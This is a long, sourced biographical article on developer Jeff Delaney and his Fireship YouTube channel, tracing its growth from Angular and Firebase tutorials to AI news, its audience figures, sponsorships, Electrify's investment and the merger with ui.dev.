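# Jeff Delaney and Fireship: from AngularFirebase tutorials to AI news

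## From AngularFirebase to Fireship, 2017 to 2021

Jeff Delaney is a self-taught American web developer and the creator of Fireship, a YouTube channel that covers programming and technology news in short, fast, humorous videos. It has about 4.3 million subscribers, and much of its output is now about artificial intelligence. Delaney started the channel in April 2017 as AngularFirebase, which offered tutorials on two Google products for building web applications, and renamed it Fireship in 2019.

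Most of the available information about Delaney's earlier career comes from him. Honeypot's 16-minute film portrait *Meet Jeff Delaney* (2023) follows him from wanting to be a pilot, through accounting, to teaching himself web development. In *Fireship.io*, a written summary of Delaney's early 2020 interview with the podcast CodingCat.dev, Alex Patterson writes that Delaney had been programming professionally for around ten years. Delaney's author biography on Leanpub's *Email the Author* page dates his own web consultancy to 2012, so by his account he was already an experienced developer when he started to teach.

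For a time he also competed on Kaggle, a site where organizations post a dataset and a prediction problem and entrants try to build the most accurate machine-learning model. In the same biography, he calls himself an expert-ranked competitor. He told CodingCat.dev that the contests took an immense amount of time and that he gave them up. They gave him some practical experience with machine learning years before AI became his channel's main subject.

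Delaney also dropped Code Diode, another early project, because his consulting clients needed Angular and Firebase. He kept the name for his account, codediodeio, on the code-hosting site GitHub. He found little material on using Angular and Firebase together, so he began making his own tutorials.

### What Angular and Firebase do

Part of a web application runs in the user's browser, where it draws the page and reacts to clicks. The rest runs on a server, where it stores the data and controls who may see or change it.

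Angular handles the part of a web app that runs in the browser. It is an open-source framework from Google, a set of ready-made code and conventions that a developer builds on, and it uses TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that adds checks on data types. Firebase replaces most of the server part. Google runs the database, login system and file storage, and the developer uses them from the browser code without setting up or maintaining a server. For work that should not happen in a browser, Firebase has Cloud Functions, small programs that run on Google's machines when an event triggers them.

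Angular's official blog describes AngularFire as the official Angular library for Firebase, with modules for the database and for logging in. The library delivers data as a continuing stream, so when a record changes in the database, the user's page updates without a reload.

Delaney made the case for using Angular with Firebase in his handbook *The Angular Firebase Survival Guide*, published on Leanpub and last updated in May 2018. He argued from a consultant's perspective that clients care about what a developer can produce, how fast, and at what cost, rather than which languages the developer knows. Angular took him a long time to learn ("I almost quit"), but he found that he worked faster once he knew the main patterns, and with Firebase he didn't have to maintain a server. He said that none of the companies whose products he recommended had sponsored him.

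The timing also helped. Firebase introduced Cloud Functions in March 2017, a month before Delaney started the channel, and a second database, Cloud Firestore, that October. Each new release gave him a subject that few other people were explaining.

The exact day the channel started is less certain than the year. Only one profile, YesPress' *Jeff Delaney*, gives 7 April 2017, and some of its other dates are wrong. For instance, it dates the launch of the course site fireship.io to 2022. Delaney was already advertising a paid membership there in a December 2019 video description, which the social-media tracker LunarCrush reproduces. The year 2017 is better supported because Delaney added a correction dated October 2017 to one of the AngularFirebase videos.

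### A lesson on user roles

The early lessons showed how to build features familiar from large websites. A lesson list headed by Fireship's *Facebook-Inspired Reactions From Scratch* includes a Twitter-style system for following other users and Reddit-style voting. A client might ask for any of these features, and each can be taught on its own in one video.

In his description of a lesson on user roles, Delaney writes that the video will show how to give an app's users three roles: reader, author and admin. A mirror of the channel lists the video alongside Fireship's *The Decline of Firebase (bundle sizes) // New JavaScript SDK First Look*. On a blog, for example, a reader may only view posts, an author may also write them, and an admin may edit or delete anyone's. Logging in only identifies a user, so the app must separately control what each user may do, and Delaney offered four ways to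 enforce this.

- **Hide elements of the page.** A reader never sees the "edit" button.
- **Prevent actions.** The code behind the button checks the user's role before it does anything.
- **Guard the routes.** Angular's router matches web addresses to screens, and a guard is a check that runs before the router opens one. A reader who types in the address of the admin page gets turned away.
- **Write database rules.** Firebase itself refuses a request from a user who lacks the right role.

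The database rules matter most because everything else on the list happens in the browser, which the user controls. Hidden buttons and guarded routes make an app pleasant to use, but they do not protect its data, because someone with a little skill can bypass the page and send a request straight to the database.

Google's Firebase documentation page *Secure data access for users and groups* shows how such a rule works. In its example, every story in a database has a list that pairs user IDs with roles, with Alice as the owner and Bob as a reader. When a request comes in, Firebase supplies the logged-in user's ID, and the rule checks it against the list. Delaney's lesson attaches roles to the user rather than to a single document, as Google's example does. He returned to the subject in Episode 75, using the newer Firestore database. In a chapter of his handbook, Leanpub's *Real World Combined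 Examples*, he recommended that episode because it secures both the browser code and the server side, and called end-to-end security "critical" for any feature of this kind.

The video's description linked to a full written version of the lesson on angularfirebase.com. Other AngularFirebase videos also came with written material. One on RxJS, a library for handling streams of data, went through about 25 examples in 15 minutes and pointed to a page with all the code. Putting the detail on a web page let the videos move quickly, and Delaney kept doing this when he later made his videos much shorter.

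A written lesson was also easier to fix. The October 2017 correction, found elsewhere in the Fireship mirror, identified the line viewers needed to change after a new version of AngularFire broke the tutorial. Delaney had the same trouble with his book. For version 6.0, he replaced all the code in the chapter of combined examples, because software updates kept making it obsolete, with a list of lessons from his site, which he promised to keep current.

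### The change of name

Delaney told CodingCat.dev that changing the channel's name from AngularFirebase was a creative decision. The old name left little room for other subjects, and he wanted to make videos about Flutter, Google's toolkit for building phone apps; Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers; and browser and server programming in general. According to Patterson's summary, the wider range also kept his creative energy up.

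The shift to general subjects may have been partly commercial. *How Fireship became YouTube's favorite programmer*, an outside commentary from Engineer's Codex, describes the main weakness of tutorial channels. Someone who came for Firebase and Angular may have no interest in React Native, a rival way of building phone apps, so the audience splits into groups that skip one another's videos. General subjects avoid this problem. In Patterson's summary of the interview, Delaney does not give this reason, but it fits what he did.

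The same commentator says the channel broadened in stages, with more jokes as the subjects grew more general. That seems right, except that the change began before the channel was renamed. One video that still linked to angularfirebase.com compared object-oriented and functional programming, two ways of organizing code that have nothing to do with Firebase. In the description, Delaney promised "infallible" answers to several questions, including whether a hotdog is a sandwich.

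Delaney kept teaching Angular and Firebase in 2019 and carried many of those lessons over to the new site. The list headed by Fireship's *Material Data Tables With Firestore* still includes a lesson on role-based authorization, along with some lessons reserved for paying members. In early 2020 he was building a library of Firebase components on the side, partly to provide material for his videos. His enthusiasm for Angular had cooled a little, though. He welcomed the smaller downloads and faster builds that came with Angular 9 and its new engine, Ivy, then the big news for Angular developers, but did not expect them to change Angular's standing much. He was more enthusiastic about Flutter, which he thought might come to rival React Native, and about WebAssembly, a technology that lets browsers run heavy programs such as video editors. In an undated text for his GitHub sponsors, reproduced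 on ecosyste.ms' *codediodeio* page, he calls himself a consultant in Firebase, Flutter and JavaScript and no longer lists Angular.

His work on the two products also led to his becoming a Google Developer Expert, a title Google gives to people outside the company for teaching and community work. David East, whose job at Google was to work with outside developers who used Firebase, nominated him. Delaney said that it had been great for meeting people and admitted that he could have made more use of the speaking engagements that Google sponsors. The year of the award is unclear. His Leanpub biography, which accompanies a book from May 2018, includes the title, but he could have edited the biography later.

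### 100 Seconds of Code

Delaney's best-known teaching format is a series that explains one language, tool or concept in about 100 seconds. It had begun by 18 December 2019, the date of an episode on Big-O notation, which describes how a program's work grows with its input. An episode on JavaScript modules followed on 2 January 2020, and one on Electron, a tool for building desktop programs with web code, in late February. The series was only weeks or months old when CodingCat.dev interviewed him, but viewers liked it and he planned to keep it as a regular feature.

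Fireship's *Rust in 100 Seconds*, which Delaney published on 12 October 2021, is a typical episode from the end of this period. Despite its title, it runs for two minutes and 29 seconds. Rust is a programming language for software that has to be fast and reliable. Delaney compares it to languages his viewers are likely to know, describing it as having the simplicity of Go and Python but the control of C.

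Ownership, the first topic on his list, is the hard idea in Rust. Every program must free memory it no longer needs. In C the programmer does this by hand, and mistakes lead to crashes and security holes. Python and Go have a garbage collector, which finds and frees unused memory while the program runs but slows it somewhat. Rust's compiler assigns each piece of data a single owner and frees the memory when that owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program may borrow the data, under rules that the compiler checks before the program runs. The remaining topics are memory management, getting started, and comparisons with Go and C.

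The video fits a lot into 149 seconds but covers only a small part of the language. It leaves out how Rust programs handle errors or run several tasks at once, and it includes no exercises. Delaney linked to the official documentation and to a folder of companion code. The guide in that folder, Fireship's *Rust in 100 seconds*, covers installing Rust, creating a project and running a program that prints "Hello, world!" It compares Rust's project file to package.json, which is familiar to JavaScript programmers. Delaney probably did not write the guide himself. Its sample output shows a folder belonging to a user called "klutch", and Fireship's *the wonderful humans who make this website possible* page lists a contributor, Kyle Leary, who goes by that name and was learning Rust.

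Comparisons of this kind save time only for viewers who already know the other half of the comparison. A JavaScript developer can find out in two and a half minutes whether Rust is worth a weekend, but someone who has never programmed will learn little more than that Rust exists and people like it. Delaney aimed to give quick insight without unnecessary detail, but which details are unnecessary depends on the viewer. This probably explains much of why, in Patterson's summary, some viewers loved the condensed style and others found it rushed.

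People were still watching the Rust episode 16 months after Delaney made it. In February 2023 the programmer and streamer known as ThePrimeagen recorded himself watching it and adding his own comments. The resulting video, ThePrimeTime's *100 Seconds of Rust* (2023), lasts ten minutes and 38 seconds, more than four times as long as the original. This is only a rough measure of how much Delaney had packed in, because reaction videos always run long. Engineer's Codex counts the series among Delaney's evergreen videos, which cover lasting subjects and keep gaining views for years. It suggests that a viewer who enjoys a two-minute episode on C will easily be tempted to watch the one on Java.

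The 100 seconds were never a strict limit, and sometimes they were only the introduction. A February 2021 episode on search engine optimization, which means getting a website to rank well in search results, defines the term in its first two minutes. It then spends more than five minutes on content, page structure and ways of generating pages.

Delaney tried other formats alongside the series. Code This, Not That sets poor code beside a better version. In 2021 he was making YouTube Shorts, clips of a minute or less, including one on why screens mix red, green and blue although schools teach red, blue and yellow. In 2022 he released the "for the Haters" videos, which turned the strongest complaints about a programming language into a comic roast. The Java video came out on April Fools' Day, and one on JavaScript followed.

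### The audience up to 2021

Few subscriber counts from these years are public. Delaney made a video to thank his first 200,000 subscribers and announce plans for a full course on Angular and Firebase. The video's description has no date, but it links to fireship.io, so he probably published it after the name change. He had nearly 275,000 subscribers by the time of his CodingCat.dev interview in early 2020, so he probably reached 200,000 in 2019 or at the very start of 2020.

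Delaney credited the growth to a steady schedule and short, focused tutorials, though nobody has tested that explanation. Most of those 275,000 people must have come for the Angular and Firebase lessons and the broader tutorials that followed, because 100 Seconds of Code was so new at the time of the interview that it can have brought in only a small part of them.

100 Seconds of Code may well have contributed more to the channel's next stage of growth. In the description of Fireship's *How to get a Million YouTube Subscribers in 100 Seconds*, Delaney wrote that reaching a million had taken him five years, which puts the milestone in about 2022. Roughly three quarters of those subscribers joined after the interview, when 100 Seconds of Code was a regular part of the channel and The Code Report, the news series he began in February 2022, had barely started.

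## The Code Report and the growth of AI news, 2022 to 2026

Delaney published the first episode of The Code Report, his news series for programmers, on 1 February 2022. He promised viewers "breaking news every programmer should know". Engineer's Codex gives the episode's title as "How a CS student tracks Elon's Private Jet with Python". Aircraft broadcast their positions by radio, and the student had written a small program that followed Elon Musk's plane through public flight data and posted its movements on Twitter. The jet was in the general news at the time.

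Most of the early episodes interested only programmers. One covered the addition to Node.js of Fetch, the standard way for a web page to request data from a server. Until then, many Node.js programmers had installed a separate package for this, such as Axios. Later in 2022, Delaney reported on running Linux on Apple's M1 laptops, on a proposed decentralized web called Web5, and on new releases of the web frameworks Astro and SvelteKit. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, ten months after the first episode, so Delaney had a working news format before AI became the main news.

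### News videos and evergreen videos

YouTube promotes videos on current topics immediately, so they get most of their views early, while evergreen videos often start slowly and build up. A channel that makes both gets sharp spikes in views on top of a rising baseline. Engineer's Codex calls this combination "genius" and adds that the YouTube strategist Paddy Galloway has noticed it on other channels, including Graham Stephan's personal finance channel.

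vidIQ's *Fireship*, a page from a YouTube analytics company, shows the spikes in its daily figures. LunarCrush's *@Fireship Fireship* lists 200 of the channel's videos with their dates, so the spikes can be matched to videos. On 11 July 2025 Delaney published a video about Grok 4, an AI model from Musk's company xAI. The whole channel had 372,000 views that day, 867,000 the next day, 506,000 the day after and 234,000 on 14 July. Views followed a similar pattern after his 16 July video on Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, with 688,000 on the following day and 226,000 two days later.

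The quietest day that month, 28 July, had 135,000 views. If older videos get about that many views every day, they account for some 4 million of the month's 9.7 million. This estimate is rough because some of those older videos were news items only a week or two old.

The LunarCrush list contains 200 videos that were still getting attention around late January 2026, and 71 of them date from 2021 or earlier. The explainer "C in 100 Seconds", from November 2021, has 3.8 million engagements after about four years, a total that probably combines views, likes and comments. A January 2025 news video on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reached 4 million in about one year.

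### Subscribers and views

The channel reached one million subscribers in about 2022. YesPress also gives that year, but the month is unknown.

According to Engineer's Codex, the channel had a record 16.9 million views and gained a record 120,000 subscribers in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and announced plugins for ChatGPT. The channel broke both records in December 2023, with over 20 million views and over 150,000 new subscribers.

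These monthly figures have no second source, and another number in the same article looks wrong. The article lists over 3 million subscribers and 200 million total views for the channel, while WizTracker, also undated, lists 3.33 million subscribers and 483 million views. If both were right, the channel would have needed more than a year of record months to gain the roughly 283 million extra views, while adding only about 300,000 subscribers. The two peaks are plausible but best treated as approximate.

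The later totals are more reliable. On 6 August 2025, vidIQ recorded 3.96 million subscribers, 621 million views and 749 videos, which rules out YesPress's claim of four million subscribers by late 2024. CreatorDB's *Fireship*, a profile for advertisers, listed 4.24 million subscribers on 25 July 2026. Electrify, the London company that invested in Fireship in 2024, reports 4.3 million subscribers and 760 million lifetime views on an undated page. That page is probably newer than CreatorDB's profile, since 4.24 million would round to 4.2 million.

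CreatorDB's figure for yearly growth is unreliable. The site lists the same gain, 50,000 subscribers, for the previous 90 days and the previous 365. vidIQ listed the channel at 3.95 million subscribers in late July 2025, so the gain over the year was about 290,000.

According to vidIQ, the channel gained about 9.7 million views and 30,000 subscribers in the 30 days to 6 August 2025, roughly half as many views and a fifth as many new subscribers as in December 2023. YouTube rounds the public subscriber counts of large channels, so the true gain could have been about 20,000 to 40,000, but even the higher figure is far below the peak. The table below divides new subscribers by views for several periods.

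| Period | New subscribers | Views | New subscribers per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 120,000 | 16.9 million | 7.1 |
| December 2023 | 150,000 | 20 million | 7.5 |
| WizTracker's count (probably 2024) to 6 August 2025 | 630,000 | 138 million | 4.6 |
| 30 days to 6 August 2025 | 30,000 | 9.7 million | 3.1 |
| 6 August 2025 to Electrify's count (2026) | 340,000 | 139 million | 2.4 |

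The channel kept a large audience but gained fewer subscribers per view. Many of the people watching in 2025 had probably subscribed already, since the channel had almost four million subscribers in a specialized field. Total views held up better than subscriber growth. If Electrify's figures date from the second half of 2026, the channel averaged between 9 and 12 million views a month after August 2025, about the same as in July 2025.

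### The share of videos about AI

PrometheusRoot's *Fireship (Jeff Delaney)*, an unsourced profile on a site about people in AI, dates AI's dominance of The Code Report to 2023. The LunarCrush list suggests a later date. In the table, a video counts as AI if its main subject is an AI model, company or coding tool.

| Year | Videos in the list | Mainly about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2021 | 71 | 0 | 0% |
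| 2022 | 28 | 1 | 4% |
| 2023 | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| 2024 | 36 | 5 | 14% |
| 2025 | 41 | 25 | 61% |
| 2026 (14 to 22 January) | 4 | 0 | 0% |

The only AI video from 2022 is an August explainer on TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. The AI column excludes three borderline videos from 2025, which cover a household robot, the year's technology trends, and an attempt to write code with a brain-wave headset and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Including them would raise the 2025 share to 68%.

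This list of the channel's videos is incomplete. Old news videos drop out as people stop watching them, so the list is likely to understate AI coverage in 2023 and 2024. Delaney's descriptions link to AI videos from those years that are missing from the list, including ones on GitHub's Copilot X, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3. They also link to missing videos on other subjects, such as the hacking of XZ, a compression tool used in Linux. The jump from 2024 to 2025 is probably real, but it may have been smaller than it appears.

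The videos Delaney tagged #thecodereport also shifted toward AI. In the list, four of the 20 tagged videos from 2024 were about AI, compared with ten of the 12 from January to April 2025. The tag last appears on 17 April 2025, although he kept making similar news videos.

A second list, from thereflex.nl, helps correct for the bias toward popular videos because it does not rank videos by engagement. It has 30 videos from about January to July 2025, and 16 are about AI by the same rule. Eleven of the 30 also appear in the LunarCrush list. Together, the two lists have 40 different videos from 1 January to 16 July, and 22 of them (55%) are about AI. Slightly more than half is therefore a better estimate for the first part of 2025 than LunarCrush's figure of about two-thirds for the same period.

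Little information is available for 2026. The *Fireship* page on Summify, a video-summary site, lists 11 videos from 14 January to 9 March. About three concern AI: one on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent; one on how AI is affecting companies that sell software by subscription; and "Cloudflare just slop forked Next.js", where "slop" is slang for careless AI output. Three others are 100-second explainers. The share of videos about AI is much lower than in 2025, but 11 videos are too few to show a change of direction. In July 2026, CreatorDB's partly AI-written profile still described AI as an increasingly prominent subject.

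### Subjects and tone

In 2023 Delaney often explained how to build things with the new AI models. One episode of The Code Report covered vector databases, which had become popular as a way to give a chatbot long-term memory. A program turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the database finds the stored texts whose embeddings are closest to the question's, and the chatbot receives them along with the question. The chatbot can then draw on documents that were not in its training data. Delaney's other AI videos that year included a lesson on building a web app with ChatGPT's help and a comic short, "A Day in the Life of a Proompt Engineer". He also made a report on Reddit's new charges for outside apps and "Zig in 100 Seconds", about a programming language.

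By the autumn of 2025 he was covering AI announcements almost as they came out. The list has nine videos from October. On 1 October he covered Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, under the title "OpenAI's new slop machine is open for business". Six days later he published "OpenAI just made your entire tech stack obsolete", about the company's DevDay conference for developers and its plan to let other companies' apps run inside ChatGPT. He also made videos about Alibaba's AI plans, OpenAI's web browser and a new version of the AI code editor Cursor. He still covered React, a popular tool for building web pages, and the 20 October outage of Amazon's cloud service. The title of the outage video, "US-EAST-1 is humanity's weakest link", refers to Amazon's group of data centers in Virginia.

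Delaney has covered Bun in both kinds of video. Bun competes with Node.js as a runtime, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. He reported on version 1.0 in September 2023 as JavaScript news. In December 2025 he reported that Anthropic had bought Bun, which made it an AI story as well. On 22 January 2026 he published "Bun in 100 Seconds", which doesn't list the purchase among its topics and should stay useful for longer than the news videos. He had published ".NET in 100 Seconds", about Microsoft's software platform, six days earlier.

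Some of the AI videos are also lessons. In one from March 2025, Delaney builds a small server using Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect an AI model to outside data and tools. The server gives Claude extra information and lets it change stored data. LunarCrush lists the video as "Claude's Model Context Protocol is here", while thereflex.nl lists it as "I Gave Claude Root Access To My Server", a title much more alarming than the lesson. Delaney evidently tried more than one title.

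Delaney's tone is dry, sarcastic and often self-mocking. Honeypot mentioned his "enigmatic voice" when promoting its film about him. Engineer's Codex points out that he fills the screen with memes and film clips because he does not show his face, and that many of his jokes make sense only to people who have programmed. He tends to repeat the industry's hype in his titles and then question it in his descriptions. He announced that a Google image model had "killed Photoshop", then asked how good it was in practice. He wrote that Musk had "trust me bro" benchmarks for Grok 4, and that the test results for GPT-5 did not add up. PrometheusRoot calls him "skeptical without being cynical", which seems fair on this evidence, though his titles alone give a more excited view of AI than his own.

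### Whether AI news made the channel grow

Engineer's Codex says that Fireship's growth "really exploded" when ChatGPT came out, because Delaney was uploading rapidly while AI companies were making announcements every day. The March 2023 record fits this explanation well. So does the response to DeepSeek in January 2025, when its R1 model appeared to match the leading American models at much lower cost and chip companies' shares fell. Delaney's two videos on the story, published two days apart, have more engagements than any other 2025 video in the LunarCrush list. The median AI video from that year also has more engagements than the median for other videos, at about 1.1 million against 0.8 million.

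December 2023 is weaker evidence. Engineer's Codex attributes that month's record to drama and events across the technology industry. LunarCrush lists two videos from the month. One shows how to run an uncensored version of Mixtral, an AI model from the French company Mistral, and has 3 million engagements. The other, a joke Short about the history of web development, has 5.3 million. Much of the Short's total may have come later, but a month with a popular Short can have very high views even without AI videos.

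The channel was also growing quickly for other reasons. It went from nearly 275,000 subscribers in early 2020 to a million in 2022, when Delaney had made at most a handful of AI videos. It then passed 3 million, probably in 2024, gaining an average of roughly 75,000 to 100,000 subscribers a month. The 120,000 gained in March 2023 was above that average, but not extraordinary. Growth sped up some time after The Code Report launched, so the news format may have contributed as much as AI did. Monthly figures for 2022 would help to separate the two effects, but none are public.

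In July 2025, a good story about programmers' working lives could draw as many viewers as a major AI release, and more than a minor one. The channel's best day in vidIQ's table, with 885,000 views, came just after a video about a programmer who had secretly held several jobs at once. Views were slightly lower the day after the Grok 4 video, and they peaked at only 539,000 after the video on Qwen3-Coder, Alibaba's AI model for programming.

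The 2025 slowdown is the largest problem for the AI explanation, because AI took up more of the channel that year than ever. LunarCrush's figures imply that the channel gained about 440,000 subscribers in the year to January 2026, or 37,000 a month. From August to January it added only about 25,000 a month, although six of the nine October videos in the list were about AI. None of its AI videos from the last three months of 2025 has more than 1.1 million engagements. Those videos had less time to collect views, but news videos get most of their views early.

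AI news probably sped up the channel's growth in 2023, when ChatGPT was new and many people wanted someone to explain it. By late 2025 model releases were routine, and most programmers who wanted Delaney's view of them had probably already subscribed.

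## Courses, sponsors and an outside investor, 2019 to 2026

Delaney was selling memberships before he renamed the channel. LunarCrush's copy of the description for his October 2018 video about Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, includes a link to AngularFirebase PRO. In the description of a July 2019 video, he offered 25% off the first payment for Fireship PRO, though he may have added the offer later.

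### From free videos to paid courses

Delaney used free videos to promote paid courses. In "Get Paid with Stripe in 100 Seconds", from May 2020, he introduced Stripe, a company that processes online payments, then invited viewers to "go further with the full course" on fireship.io. The description also linked to the course's free source code and to PRO, with a discount code. He had done the same a month earlier with Vue, a tool for building web pages.

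Many descriptions from 2019 to 2021 also linked to a phone quiz app built with Flutter and Firebase. Fireship published the app's code on GitHub, along with code for its courses on Stripe and the website-building frameworks SvelteKit and Next.js. Anyone could read or copy the finished programs, so PRO members were mostly paying for the explanations and exercises.

Delaney tells visitors in Fireship's *Learn to Code faster* that "you can't learn to code by watching videos". His YouTube videos brought people to the site, where they could build projects, take quizzes and earn what he called "useless XP points". Every course began with free lessons.

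In January 2026 Fireship's course list had 16 current courses, all marked "pro", and six older ones under the heading "these courses might taste a little stale". The current courses still included Angular with Firebase, and seven of the 16 had a Firebase tag. None was about AI, although more than half of the channel's 2025 videos were, so AI news probably suited advertisers better than it suited Delaney's own courses.

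His descriptions advertise discounts rather than prices. A code from February 2021 gave 30% off until that Friday, and another gave 40% off for Black Friday in 2022. He also had smaller sources of income. He asked for $1 sponsorships on GitHub, sold a MySQL-themed pillow, and offered his video on Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, as an NFT.

### Sponsors

Some of Delaney's early sponsors were also the subjects of the videos they sponsored. In the description of "MongoDB in 100 Seconds", published on 14 July 2021, he wrote that he had worked with the database company's team "to prioritize this video" but had "full creative control". MongoDB supplied $200,000 in cloud credits for his viewers. The next day he published an episode on Astro and noted that it was not sponsored. That September, an employee of Sanity, which sells a system for managing website content, appeared in a video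 about such systems.

Later sponsors usually had an offer at the top of the description of a video that wasn't about them. Brilliant, which sells online lessons in math and science, had one at least nine times between June 2024 and January 2026.

Sponsorship of the news videos seems to have become routine around the start of 2025. In the LunarCrush list, at least 14 of the 20 videos from 2024 tagged #thecodereport have no outside offer at the top, while ten of the 12 from January to April 2025 have one. At least eight of the nine October 2025 videos had a sponsor, and three of those sponsors sold AI coding tools. The table gives some examples from 2025.

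| Date | Subject of the video | Sponsor | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Llama 4, Meta's AI model | Augment | AI coding assistant |
| 16 July | Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool | Brilliant | Online lessons |
| 6 August | Genie 3, Google DeepMind's generator of virtual worlds | Warp | Command-line program with AI agents |
| 1 October | Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator | Blitzy | AI code generation for large companies |
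| 7 October | OpenAI's DevDay | JetBrains | Junie, an AI coding agent |
| 21 October | Amazon's cloud outage | Traycer | Tool for directing coding agents |
| 30 October | Cursor 2.0, an AI code editor | PostHog | Software for analyzing how people use an app |

A company that sells a coding agent gains if Delaney praises its product or criticizes a rival's. It also gains if he makes programmers feel they will fall behind without AI tools. The conflict of interest is weaker in some of these videos than in others. For instance, Blitzy does not compete with a video generator, but Junie competes with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

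In the description of the DevDay video, Delaney warned that OpenAI wanted to turn ChatGPT into a platform that locks its users in. That warning suited JetBrains, but he may well have written it without the company's money. He had made a similar complaint in June 2023, when Reddit raised its charges for outside apps, and that video's description has no sponsor at the top.

Some sponsors profit from his skepticism about AI, so it is not good evidence of independence either. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, invited viewers in September 2025 to "catch all your AI slop code". Programmers who distrust AI-written code have more reason to buy a tool that checks it.

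The clearest evidence of influence would be a contract that let a sponsor approve the whole script, or a sponsor or former employee describing changes made at a sponsor's request. Without either, someone could compare how Delaney treated a company before and after it paid him, or check whether he ignored sponsors' failures more often than their rivals'. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

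In the MongoDB note, Delaney says the company's involvement moved the video up his list, so a sponsor did affect his choice of subject. For two 2025 videos, it is hard to tell whether the sponsor or the subject came first. Neon, which hosts Postgres databases, sponsored one on replacing a whole set of tools with Postgres. Hostinger, which rents out servers, sponsored one on running the automation program n8n on a rented server.

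A January 2025 video on technology trends promoted the free career guide of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, through a link made for Fireship's viewers. This was probably also a paid promotion. 80,000 Hours explains in *what youtube channels do you watch* that it partners with YouTube creators and looks for audiences similar to its own. In a forum thread, *nice 1min 80 000 hours ad on youtube video*, the person who negotiated its deal with the British YouTuber Tom Scott described approving the script and the filmed result, while encouraging creators to use their own tone. This kind of approval is normal for an advert but would be a problem if it extended to the news.

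### Electrify's investment

The increase in sponsored news videos came soon after Delaney took on Electrify, an investor that sells sponsorships. Electrify says the partnership began in 2024 and that it has since developed new content, strengthened the team and expanded the Fireship brand across platforms.

Ian Shepherd, Owen Maher and Justin Reizes founded Electrify in London in May 2021. In *Electrify raises $85 million to invest in long-form YouTube content*, a September 2023 article for the trade news site Tubefilter, Hale reported that the company usually took around 50% of a channel and a share of its profits, and aimed to "at least treble the revenue and profit". Electrify raised the $85 million from Capital D, a private equity fund, and said it would invest the money in YouTube channels and other businesses founded by creators.

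According to Electrify's *We scale creator businesses*, the company now usually buys 50% or more of a business at a price based on current and expected profits, and the founder keeps creative control. Electrify shares in the profits as a part-owner but takes no separate cut of a channel's YouTube advertising revenue. It also manages sponsorships from the first briefing to the final approvals, and it delivered more than 500 sponsored videos across its channels in 2025.

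This would explain why so many of Fireship's news videos had sponsors by early 2025. More companies also had AI tools to advertise, which could be another reason.

Electrify's pages don't give the size of its stake in Fireship or the price. A majority stake is likely, given Electrify's usual terms, but those terms may have changed since 2024. The nearest comparison is Simple History, an animated channel with nearly 5 million subscribers and about 20 million views a month. Tubefilter's *Animated YouTube channel Simple History gets 7-figure investment from Electrify Video Partners* (2024) reports the seven-figure amount but not the size of the stake. Fireship had a similar number of views in its record month of December 2023, so a seven-figure deal is a reasonable guess. But an Electrify representative quoted in Tubefilter's *Creator funding firm Electrify invests in education YouTube channel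 Veritasium* (2023) put its deals at anything from "several hundred thousand dollars to many millions".

Delaney does not appear to have publicly explained the deal, and it is unclear who now writes and voices the videos. In November 2024 Fireship credited three other developers, Alex Guja, Kyle Leary and Sabz, but for work on the website. According to its description, an April 2025 video will help viewers avoid "mistakes I've made in the past", which sounds like Delaney, although a colleague could have written it in his voice. Electrify offers to help founders step back from daily work, but does not list this among the things it has done for Fireship.

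In 2026 Electrify also invested in The Rundown, Rowan Cheung's AI newsletter business, to help it expand its newsletters, courses, podcasts and video. Electrify offers advertisers campaigns that involve several of its creators, so a company selling an AI tool may be able to buy promotion from both Fireship and The Rundown through the same sales team.

### Fireship.dev and ui.dev

On 9 December 2025, Fireship's video descriptions still linked to the PRO page on fireship.io. By 16 January 2026, they linked to fireship.dev instead, with the slogan "Brain food for developers". The new site sold courses from ui.dev, a company run by the JavaScript teacher Tyler McGinnis.

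The two businesses seem to have been separate until at least the spring of 2025. In 2024 McGinnis listed ui.dev on his GitHub profile alongside react.gg, a course on React, and Bytes, a JavaScript newsletter. Fireship promoted react.gg in May 2025, offering viewers 30% off "during their launch sale". The word "their" suggests the course still belonged to someone else.

In January 2026 Fireship was selling a yearly ui.dev subscription on fireship.dev for $495, with 5% off for a team of five. By June react.gg was selling the same library at the same price under the name "Fireship Pro". The React course alone cost $375. Fireship's *Code of Conduct* applies to everyone who takes part in fireship.dev and its events.

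The two companies' own sites therefore confirm that they had combined their course businesses by January 2026, but not whether there was a purchase or, if so, who bought whom. Electrify may have arranged the combination, since its services include helping creators expand into courses and newsletters, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

The name Fireship Pro now covers a different set of courses. Besides the React course, react.gg lists seven others, all on JavaScript, TypeScript or React tools. Delaney's courses on Flutter, Linux and Angular with Firebase are not among them. Toolradar's directory entry *ui.dev*, which uses both names for the company, confirmed the $495 price on 20 October 2026. Its reviewer called the price expensive for an individual, especially without a monthly plan or a free trial.

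Bytes probably came along with ui.dev, but neither side confirms this on the pages cited here. Bytes' *Your weekly dose of JavaScript* listed about 210,000 readers in September 2025, and the readers it quotes credit the newsletter to McGinnis and ui.dev. Bytes' 500th issue, *By the numbers* (2026), reviews the newsletter's history without mentioning Fireship or a new owner.

### The dispute over investor-owned channels

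Viewers often worry that an investor will cut costs, chase easy views or replace the host. Veritasium, a science channel with 21.3 million subscribers, is the best comparison for Fireship because its founder, Derek Muller, has publicly responded to these worries about Electrify.

Muller sold part of the channel in April 2023. He had hired a few people, but he was still working many nights instead of putting his children to bed. Electrify offered to take over hiring, production, taxes and other business matters while he remained an owner. Tubefilter reported the investment that May, but many viewers still didn't know about it when they noticed in late 2025 that he was appearing less often. According to Tubefilter's *For almost a decade, Veritasium was a one-man show* (2026), these viewers wondered whether a new corporate owner was cutting costs, and whether the channel would turn to generative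 AI or give up long videos for Shorts.

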